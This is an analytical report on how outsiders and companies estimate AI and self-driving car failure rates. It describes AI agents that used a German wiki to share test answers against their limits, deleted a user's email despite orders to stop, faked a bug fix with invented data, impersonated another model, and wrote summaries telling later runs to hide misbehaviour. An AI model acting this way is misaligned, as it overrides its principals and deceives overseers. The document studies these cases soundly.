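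Outside evidence has sometimes contradicted company figures. In 2025 one study of posts on Reddit, Quora and other sites ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. OpenAI found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. Chatterji and colleagues argue that the online posts were unrepresentative. This is plausible, since people have more reason to write about getting emotional support from a chatbot than about using one to shorten an email. OpenAI's model applied the self-expression label too rarely, but it would have had to miss the great majority of these conversations for them to be the most common use.

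Surveys can also differ from usage data. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could do on its own, and linked their answers to samples of their conversations. They generally gave a higher share than Anthropic had calculated from the tasks it saw people in their occupations doing with Claude. This may be because the survey mostly reached frequent users. People may also overestimate what AI can do, or use it for tasks that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic ran the survey itself, so this isn't an independent check.

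There is little independent evidence about the mental health figures. Some may eventually come from lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT and mental health, which a California court has combined into a single proceeding. Such cases can force a company to hand over internal records, although the public may not see them.

OpenAI has made it possible to partly check its topic figures. Chatterji and colleagues published their model's labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. Outsiders can label some of these messages by hand, estimate how often the model is wrong about each topic, and correct the published shares. The corrected figures would still depend on the model making similar mistakes on private ChatGPT messages. A company could allow similar corrections to its figures on suicide and psychosis by publishing its classifiers' error rates, which it could measure on private conversations without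 releasing the conversations.

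## Finding misbehaviour in public transcripts and websites

Company statistics can miss rare behaviour, but outsiders can look for it in public sources. Users often post a conversation when an AI system does something alarming, and agents with internet access sometimes leave traces on public websites. In 2026, one group of researchers searched posts on X for cases of AI systems deceiving or disobeying people, and another found thousands of messages from AI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki.

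### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) examined posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They wrote the study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

The search found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. The researchers call these "transcripts" in their abstract, but many were probably complaints or speculation with an image attached.

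Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and scored its evidence from 0 to 9. A post that makes a claim without evidence scores 2. To score 5, a post needs a transcript or screenshot in which scheming, or something like it, is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. A post that scores 7 should worry a sceptical expert. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and left out cases that came from experiments.

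Several posts often described the same event, so software grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were similar enough. The researchers checked 14 viral cases by hand. This left 698 incidents, though the software may have missed some duplicates or merged separate incidents from two users.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. If Opus had scored every post one point lower, the total would have been about 180. The researchers compared nine models with two human experts on 52 posts and chose Opus because it agreed best with the experts' consensus, with a weighted kappa of 0.77. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. But the researchers picked those posts to include clear examples of each behaviour, so the test may have been easier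 than the real task. The test was also far too small to rule out a low rate of false alarms. A rate of one in 500 screened posts would account for about 370 of the 895.

The label "scheming-related" is also broader than it sounds, because an incident counts if the system either acted against its user's wishes or hid something. In one case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an agent was asked to start Claude Opus, failed, and then pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

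The incident that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An agent proposed a change to the code, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The evidence for this case is much stronger than a typical screenshot, because Shambaugh wrote his own account and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which did not explicitly ask for such behaviour.

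### Why the monthly count rose

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Meanwhile, posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts with a negative reaction to AI by a factor of 1.3. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. More talk about AI can't fully explain it either, since the share of screened posts that scored 5 or more roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

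However, the count depends on several things besides how models behave:

incidents found = amount of use × rate of misbehaviour × share of cases posted × share of posts that the search catches

If use tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence, the number of cases found would be 4.8 times as high with no change in the models.

Use of agents was growing fast enough to account for much of the rise. In the open-source projects where Khosravani and Mockus found AI-labelled commits, the share of commits with such labels grew about fourfold between December 2025 and March 2026. That figure covers only code, but many of the incidents on X also involved coding agents. Adjusting for the growth in screened posts doesn't correct for the growing use of agents, because those posts include complaints about ordinary chatbots. Agents can do things that chatbots without tools can't,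 such as delete a database, so incidents would increase as people switched to agents even if total use of AI stayed the same.

People may also have become more willing to post. A viral story about an agent that ignored its instructions can lead other users to recognise the same behaviour and take a screenshot. Well-documented cases would then increase faster than vague complaints, which is the pattern in the data.

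Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these explanations. They note that several more capable agents came out during the period, including the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, and that the rise could come from better models, wider adoption, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave. They conclude that their method can't reliably track that tendency over time, but they still think the counts can help spot sudden spikes that deserve investigation. This seems right, since an investigator can then find out what caused the spike.

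Outsiders could partly separate the causes of a rise in reports by tracking reports about one snapshot of a model. Its weights don't change, so the rise would have to come from how people used it, how often they posted, or changes to the software around it. But few posts identify the snapshot, and developers would still need to publish its monthly usage figures.

### Forged screenshots and unclear intent

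Share links are much harder to forge than screenshots. Anyone can forge a screenshot by editing the text of a web page in their browser before capturing it. A share link opens a copy of the conversation on the chatbot company's own site, where the user can't rewrite the model's answers. The user may still have provoked those answers, and custom instructions saved in the account may not appear on the shared page.

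Screenshots are often the only evidence of what an agent did on someone's computer, because that work doesn't happen in a chatbot conversation that can be shared by link. The incidents that could do the most harm therefore tend to be documented by screenshots, which are easier to fake than shared links.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the scoring model to mark down jokes, advertising and implausible claims, and to choose the lower score when unsure. This should remove careless fakes but not convincing ones. They accept that some fakes may remain and suggest contacting the people who posted them. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but together they can reveal a problem worth studying.

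Even a genuine transcript rarely shows conclusively what the system was trying to do. One user asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to "clear the cache", and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. It may have run the delete command on the wrong folder by mistake. The researchers say that the more severe harms they found are hard to attribute to scheming and could have resulted from misunderstood instructions. They told the scoring model to assume an ordinary error if in doubt, but they admit that the boundary between error and scheming is blurred.

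In some incidents, the evidence of intent is the system's confession. One coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug, then invented data to make the fix look real. It told its user it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". Such confessions are weak evidence of intent, because language models easily produce plausible explanations for their behaviour, especially ones the user has already suggested. The researchers give a similar warning about chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. They put more trust in incidents where the actions themselves are visible.

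Knowing why a model caused harm, such as the loss of a user's photographs, helps predict what later models will do, even though the user may not care about the cause. More capable models should misread fewer instructions, but if a model hides its mistakes on purpose, more capable versions may get better at hiding them.

### 18,000 posts on a German wiki

In August 2026, researchers led by Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, discovered that AI agents had been using DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site about programming, as a message board. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts across several sites, roughly 17,000 of them on DSE wiki. Moderators had deleted some of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to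 SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The agents were answering a series of timed questions that required looking up facts online, such as tobacco use in the United States in 1990. They were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so they used the wiki to pool answers and learn which questions were coming next. They posted their first links on 24 May and began coordinating in large numbers on 16 June. Over the next seven days they made around 13,000 edits.

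The researchers had no access to any company's records. They attributed the agents to OpenAI from what the agents had written and from the network addresses of the site's editors and visitors:

| Evidence | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Names | Agents called themselves "OpenAIResearcher", "OAIResearchMar26" and similar |
| Source of the edits | 98.5% came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses |
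| Page requests | ChatGPT's page-fetching tool usually opened a page within minutes of an edit, and made 380,901 requests in June |
| Scale | More than 3,700 different agent names over six weeks |
| Human visitors | From 21 June, visits from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI and 42 others with similar browsing patterns |
| Timing | Edits on 26 of 30 days, then a sudden stop on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July |

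### How strong was the attribution?

The names are weak evidence, since anyone can choose a name. Models from other companies have also sometimes called themselves ChatGPT. People can pose as agents. The news site 404 Media found that humans could post under any agent's name on Moltbook, a social network supposedly reserved for AI agents. But a hoaxer in this case would have had to write thousands of posts about obscure statistics on a site that hardly anyone read, so a hoax was never very likely.

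The Azure addresses are somewhat better evidence. Suppose a group of OpenAI's agents had a 90% chance of running on Azure, and a group from another organisation had a 20% chance. Finding that the agents ran on Azure would then multiply the odds that they were OpenAI's by 4.5. It would be a mistake to multiply by 4.5 again for each of the 17,000 edits, because whoever ran the agents probably ran them all in the same place.

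The page requests are stronger evidence because OpenAI publishes the addresses its fetching tool uses, and an outsider can't easily send requests from them without using an OpenAI product. Requests from the tool repeatedly followed edits within minutes, which makes it very likely that the agents ran on OpenAI's models.

It was harder to tell whether OpenAI or one of its customers was running the agents. Von Arx and colleagues thought it unlikely that a customer had connected OpenAI's models to its own computers on Azure, because the activity would have been expensive for an outsider and the questions did not match any public test they could find. They also argued that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents attempted. This last argument is the weakest, because filters sometimes fail or are missing, as Anthropic's were on its contractor platforms.

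The visits from OpenAI's addresses are difficult to fake. Public registries show which organisation holds each block of addresses, and 13 of the visitors' addresses were in OpenAI's blocks. The researchers attributed the other 42 to employees only because their browsing was similar, so those attributions are less certain. If the agents' work had been equally likely to end on any day of a 30-day period, it would have had about a one in 15 chance of ending on the day of the first visits or the day after. The visits and the sudden stop therefore suggest that OpenAI found out and intervened.

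They don't show who was running the agents, however. If OpenAI had discovered a customer misusing its models, its staff would also have looked at the wiki and cut the customer off. The case that OpenAI itself was running the agents depended mainly on the cost, the unfamiliar questions and the missing safeguards. Together these made it probable, but a careful reader in early September could still have had some doubt.

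### OpenAI's acknowledgement

The researchers published their report on 4 September 2026. OpenAI at first neither confirmed nor denied the attribution. According to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, a spokesperson said the company had not yet reviewed the findings because the researchers had not shared them in advance.

The next day, OpenAI confirmed the central claim. Its statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, described the "wiki incident" as one in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites". This was unusually clear confirmation from inside the company that the outsiders' attribution was right, but one case doesn't show how often such attributions are right.

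OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident separately because it considered the incident similar to misbehaviour it had already reported. It accepted that it needed to expand its disclosure practices. In its statement, OpenAI didn't say how many agents were involved, when they were active or when staff found out. *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that officials had known for weeks and that OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about what it knew or why it had waited. If the researchers are right about the visits on 21 June, some employees had known for almost 11 weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, so regulators may have known more than the public.

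The agents' chains of thought still aren't public. Von Arx and colleagues could see only what the agents had posted, and thought the reasoning would reveal much more about the agents' motives and strategy. For example, it might show whether the agents understood that they weren't supposed to write to the internet, or whether they expected anyone to object to their sharing answers. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the agents were being trained or tested. If they were being trained, they may have been rewarded for answers they got by cheating, which could make later models more likely to cheat.

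Access allowed the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach to study the agents' reasoning as well as their actions (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) that OpenAI kept the wiki out of that investigation. He argues that this left out an important part of the story, because the agents on the wiki had started from harmless search tasks. He also argues that companies should no longer be free to decide whether to disclose such events.

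### Sites that nobody could trace

After the researchers published their data, other people looked for the same agents on other sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases found on the wiki, and began sharing new sites within hours. Over the following days, Reuters reported at least ten more sites and Fortune reported 12. A volunteer group that Wiedermann-Möller belongs to counted at least 14, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

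Most of these finds were only a few posts, and many had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had written, but for most sites they couldn't identify the company responsible. They usually lacked the evidence that had made the wiki case strong, such as records of visits from a company's own network. OpenAI's statement mentioned "several internet sites" without naming them, so it didn't show which of the other sites its agents had used.

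Inc. Russia reports that Kenneth Russell DeGraff, another independent researcher, linked at least six of the sites to the same agents as the wiki by finding identical codes, document numbers and web links. On a Polish forum, he found almost 120 messages about collecting cancer statistics from the state of Iowa. In these messages, agents handed tasks to one another using phrases that also appeared in thousands of edits on DSE wiki.

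A matching long document number is better evidence than a matching writing style, because two unrelated groups are unlikely to use the same number by chance. The match is weaker evidence if both groups were given the same questions, since they would then look up the same documents. Anyone could have copied details from the wiki into new posts after 4 September, so a match counts for much more if the site's own records show that the post was made earlier.

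Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, graded their evidence by confidence and did not attribute all the activity to one source. They found about 30,000 scans on urlquery.net, a public service for checking suspicious web links, that may have come from AI agents. They linked at least some of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. They are fairly confident that agents were active on the site by 6 March 2026, more than two months before the first posts on DSE wiki, and found weaker signs of agent activity from November 2025.

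### Existence without a rate

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a behaviour can happen outside an experiment. This matters because critics of earlier research on scheming had argued that its artificial scenarios encouraged models to misbehave. Weaker cases can also provide evidence when taken together. If each of the 30 highest-scoring incidents on X had only a one in five chance of being genuine, and the cases were independent, the chance that none was genuine would be about 0.1%.

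To turn the cases into a rate, we would need to know how much people used the systems and what share of cases reached the researchers. Suppose people ran a billion agent sessions during the five months of the X study. If users posted one case in ten in a form the search could find, the 698 incidents would correspond to about seven cases per million sessions. If they posted one in 10,000, the rate would be about seven per thousand. Shaffer Shane and colleagues agree that they can't calculate a rate without data on total use. They think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, because many users don't recognise misbehaviour or can't share transcripts from work.

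Their sample also favours clumsy deception, since users can post only what they notice. If models became better at hiding deception, reported incidents could fall even as deception increased. For the same reason, a lack of reports of a behaviour is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The researchers found no sandbagging, for example, but they attribute this to its definition, which refers to behaviour in tests.

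The wiki data have a similar gap, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents received similar tasks and never posted anything. The agents that posted used more than 3,700 names, but one agent may have used several. If each name was one agent, the share that posted would be more than nine in ten if 4,000 agents had such tasks, and less than one in a thousand if four million did. Even counting known events requires care, because the OECD's incident monitor dates the wiki incident to 2023 in one entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), and to 2024 in another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026).

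A developer can calculate some of these rates from its own logs. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misbehaviour and published six reports under it. OpenAI warned that the reports described individual instances and did not show how often its models misbehaved, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, but one report did include a rate. During long tasks, OpenAI's models write summaries of their progress so that they can continue later, and some of these summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those it monitored while training GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders could not have calculated either figure from public posts. Both figures come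 from training, so the rates may be different when people use the finished products.

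## Turning incident reports into failure rates

Because OpenAI knew how many of its models' progress summaries it had checked, it could calculate how often they contained instructions to hide misbehaviour. Outsiders who collect incidents usually have only the number of incidents. To turn that into a failure rate, they also need the exposure (the amount of use in which those incidents occurred), a consistent definition of failure, and an estimate of how many failures go unreported. To judge whether the rate is high, they need a fair comparison.

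Researchers have made the most progress in turning incident reports into failure rates with self-driving cars. A mile is an obvious unit of exposure, American regulators collect crash reports, and police records show how often human drivers crash. But the same cars can look much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers, depending on what the researcher counts.

### Disengagements in California

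Since 2014 California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage and "disengagements", the occasions when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

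Dividing miles by disengagements gives a number that looks like a safety score. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog highlighted that Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before.

Nuro's cars may have got worse, but the average could also have fallen because the company tested them on harder roads. Suppose a company's cars need help once every 5,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 500 miles downtown. If it does 10% of its driving downtown, it will average about 2,600 miles per disengagement. If it raises that share to 50%, the average will drop to about 900 miles, even though the cars drive as well as before. A company can also raise its average by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they take over, which probably makes the tests more dangerous.

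The California DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They also leave out cars operating under a deployment permit, so a company's most mature service may not appear in them.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The version the department described in February replaced disengagements with other measures, including total miles, traffic violations and hard braking. It defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Unlike a count of disengagements, this measure doesn't depend on how readily a safety driver takes over. But braking hard is sometimes the right thing to do, for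 instance when a child runs into the road, so a low count isn't always a good sign.

### Three crash rates from the same miles

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use during the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the crash counts are not adjusted for exposure.

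In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used these reports to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. They work for IIHS, a road safety institute funded by insurers. They began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed about a quarter of these incidents because they happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no real crash, as with one car that had only run over some debris.

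The remaining 736 crashes still weren't comparable with police records. Companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported to the police. The researchers therefore read each crash's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes.

Only Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, had published its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Its cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver. People driving in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The result for Waymo depends heavily on which crashes count:

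| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 driverless crashes left after cleaning | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those that a person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those that a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row unfairly compares minor scrapes with crashes serious enough for a police report. The researchers' main result is the second row, which has a 95% interval of 60% to 75% lower. They included the doubtful cases to avoid biasing the result in Waymo's favor.

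The researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report is subjective, but the federal records allow a rough check. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged too minor to report. If they had counted every crash with police involvement instead, the total for all companies would have been about 180 rather than 159. If Waymo's crashes rose by the same proportion, its rate would still be about 64% below that of human drivers.

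Definitions that look objective can also mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. This gap exaggerates the difference in damage, because fleet operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Treating towing as a sign of a serious crash would therefore make self-driving cars' crashes seem more serious than they are.

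The reporting rules also changed in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits theirs and causes less than $1,000 of damage, unless the crash meets one of the criteria for serious crashes, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment. A fall in reports after that date therefore doesn't show that the cars became safer.

Reporting is even less consistent for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Some manufacturers receive crash data directly from their cars, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. If one learns of 90 and the other of 30, the manufacturer with better data will appear three times as dangerous.

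IIHS and others asked for better data, but NHTSA decided in May 2026 to leave the order unchanged. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning system for defects and says that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies. NHTSA can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company. This is a reasonable way to find defects, but it leaves the public unable to calculate a crash rate for most operators.

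Jang partly makes up for the missing mileage by comparing how often driverless cars strike another car from behind with how often they are struck. Every rear-end crash between two cars has one of each, so the two numbers are equal across all human drivers. Among the more serious crashes of driverless cars, Jang found that they struck another car 0.12 times for each time they were struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). If cars get hit from behind in proportion to how far they drive, driverless cars hit other vehicles from behind about an eighth as often per mile as human drivers do.

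The ratio would make driverless cars look safer than they are if they braked abruptly and so got hit more often. Teoh and colleagues found no sign of this for Waymo. Its cars were hit from behind about 40% less often per mile than human drivers were, although the interval just includes no difference. For the other companies combined, Jang's ratio was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45, so the evidence about them is much weaker.

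### Waymo's miles and the human benchmark

The first mileage-based comparisons had very little data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) calculated that Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 15.5 for Uber drivers. But Waymo had driven only about a million miles there, so chance alone could account for about 8 to 24 crashes.

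Its rival Cruise had a rate of 58.6 under one permit and 63.9 under another, about four times that of the Uber drivers. Cruise's own reports contained higher rates for human ride-hail drivers, up to 50.5. Compared with that highest rate, Cruise's cars were only 16% to 27% worse, so the result depended as much on the human benchmark as on the data on the cars.

In 2024 Waymo's researchers published a comparison based on 7.14 million miles. They found 55% fewer crashes reported to the police and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had. By June 2026 the company had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the reductions on that page:

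| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% |

Chance can't explain a gap this large, even with only three crashes. If nine serious crashes were expected and Waymo had only three by luck, its underlying rate would still be about 85% below the human one. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, so the count could rise as more reports arrive. Three more serious crashes would reduce the gap from 95% to about 90%.

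The human crash rate is harder to estimate. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 for the same city. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises its benchmark by almost half. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. The two estimates also cover different periods and areas.

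Waymo also counts more injuries in crashes involving its own cars, including minor ones that Teoh and colleagues thought nobody would have reported to the police. These differences roughly cancel out across all cities, where the two studies put the reduction in injury crashes at 82% and 81%, but not in San Francisco, where they put it at 90% and 76%. Waymo's cars look considerably safer than human drivers on either method, but the exact percentage depends on adjustments that are hard to verify.

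The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that replacing the average driver with a Waymo would probably prevent crashes, but not that the cars drive as well as an alert, sober person. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars drive no better, because there are fewer people to hurt.

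Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts only crashes involving contact with its own vehicle, because police data on human drivers have the same limit. This rule makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out some harmful crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo.

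### When the operator supplies the data

Waymo supplies the data on its mileage and the descriptions of its crashes, and it chose the benchmark for its own study. Teoh and colleagues used a different benchmark but still relied on Waymo's mileage data and crash descriptions.

Waymo's reported mileage is unlikely to be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. Its 64 crashes would match the human rate only if it had driven about 16 million miles in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, which would mean it had overstated its mileage threefold. Passengers, city officials and investors would have had a good chance of noticing.

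The descriptions of crashes are a more realistic concern. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these descriptions, with instructions to rely only on where the vehicles made contact. In 26 crashes, the separately recorded damage showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. The model's classification matched the damage record in only seven. Jang attributes the mismatch to how operators frame their accounts. Human readers may be less influenced by this framing, but they have to work from the same text.

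Insurance claims provide a partial check because the other people in a crash file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The study isn't fully independent, because the insurer Swiss Re collaborated on it with Waymo and the rates depend on Waymo's mileage data.

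### The evaluation contract

Lin, Guo and colleagues (September 2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that such problems will arise with any deployed AI system. Companies and regulators collect data to find faults or check compliance, and other people then use it to rank systems. The paper describes four mismatches between data and conclusions, and proposes that anyone comparing systems first write an "evaluation contract" stating the assumptions the comparison needs.

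| Mismatch | Example from self-driving cars | What the contract should state |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Treating few disengagements as proof of safety | The ability in question, and why the outcome measures it |
| Exposure | Comparing crash counts without mileage | The opportunities for failure, including the denominator |
| Domain | Applying results from sunny city streets to snowy highways | The conditions that the conclusion covers |
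| Capture | Comparing a manufacturer that receives crash data with one that waits for complaints | How someone records, classifies and releases each event |

The contract also covers who has access to the data, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluator is. Lin and colleagues accept that the operator often has to take part, because nobody else has the logs. They recommend open methods and, where possible, independent replication.

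Suppose someone claims that one medical chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses less often than another. To test this, an evaluator would have to define "dangerous", perhaps as a dose that a pharmacist would refuse to dispense. The evaluator would count questions about doses, not all conversations, and state whether the users were doctors or patients. They would also have to say how wrong answers would be found. If one company has pharmacists review a random sample while the other waits for complaints, the two counts can't be compared.

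Lin and colleagues did not test any of this on real data, and the contract doesn't show how large an error each mismatch causes. Some are large. In the Waymo data, changing which crashes count moved the rate from 83% above that of human drivers to 68% below it.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A system with no known failures doesn't have a failure rate of zero. If it fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For a large number of trials, that gives

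upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, that would take about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total.

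A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by having none. A fleet ten times as safe would pass about 74% of the time.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, so Waymo would have expected 1.1 if it were no safer. It would then have had about a one in three chance of seeing none, which makes the clean record weak evidence about deaths. (The 2.2 counts vehicles in fatal crashes and the 1.09 counts deaths, so the two rates aren't interchangeable.)

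Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but that isn't enough to show how its death rate compares with the national rate. Its safety page combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show on its own whether those miles were free of deaths. The national death rate also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in their rate can be detected after fewer miles, but using that rate to judge the risk of death assumes that the two rates fall together.

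The bound is more worrying for chatbots because people use them so much. If testers find no failures in 10,000 conversations, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. To show that there would be fewer than 1,000, the testers would need about three million conversations without a failure.

Testers can also miss failures that occur in their tests. If their grading software catches only 60% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(0.6n). With n = 10,000 test conversations, that allows up to 500,000 failures in a billion conversations.

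The test must also resemble real use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves someone in a mental health crisis. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten of these, and even if the chatbot handled all ten well, it could still fail in up to 26% of such conversations. Testers can deliberately collect more crisis conversations, but to calculate an overall failure rate, they need to know how common these are in real use. The bound no longer applies if the developer changes the model, or if an attacker searches for inputs that make it fail.

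Chatbots also lack an agreed unit of exposure. If a conversation has ten messages on average, one failure per 1,000 conversations is the same as one per 10,000 messages, and a company can choose whichever sounds better. Chatbots rarely have a human benchmark either. Police record car crashes, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how often friends, search engines or family doctors give bad advice.

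### AI incident databases

Several organisations keep public lists of harm from all kinds of AI. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, accepts submissions from the public, and its editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or one already listed. The OECD's monitor is much more automated. It gathers news articles, and AI writes each entry's summary and the explanation of why the event counts as an incident.

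Automation can make one event look like several. The monitor has three entries about OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. Two misdate the event to 2023 and 2024, and the third, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, gives no year and combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who counted entries by year would date the first website takeovers by AI agents three years too early.

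The details also differ. Two entries mention more than 15,000 edits, while the third mentions more than 18,000 messages. Two list the general public as the affected group, while the third lists businesses and adds economic harm. A researcher who sorted incidents by victim or type of harm would therefore put the same episode in different categories.

Editors of an incident database can merge duplicates and correct dates, but they can't add events that nobody reported. Journalists write about AI failures that are severe, strange or connected to a famous company. Suppose chatbots contribute to ten deaths and 100,000 minor errors in a year. If the press covers half of the deaths and one in 10,000 of the errors, the database will contain five deaths and ten errors. Deaths will make up a third of the entries but about one in 10,000 of the failures.

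The share of failures that gets covered also changes over time. The fiftieth lawsuit over a chatbot may get far less coverage than the first. But after a widely reported scandal, journalists may look for similar cases and find some they would previously have missed. Comparing two databases through capture-recapture would reveal little of what is missing, because both depend on the same news stories.

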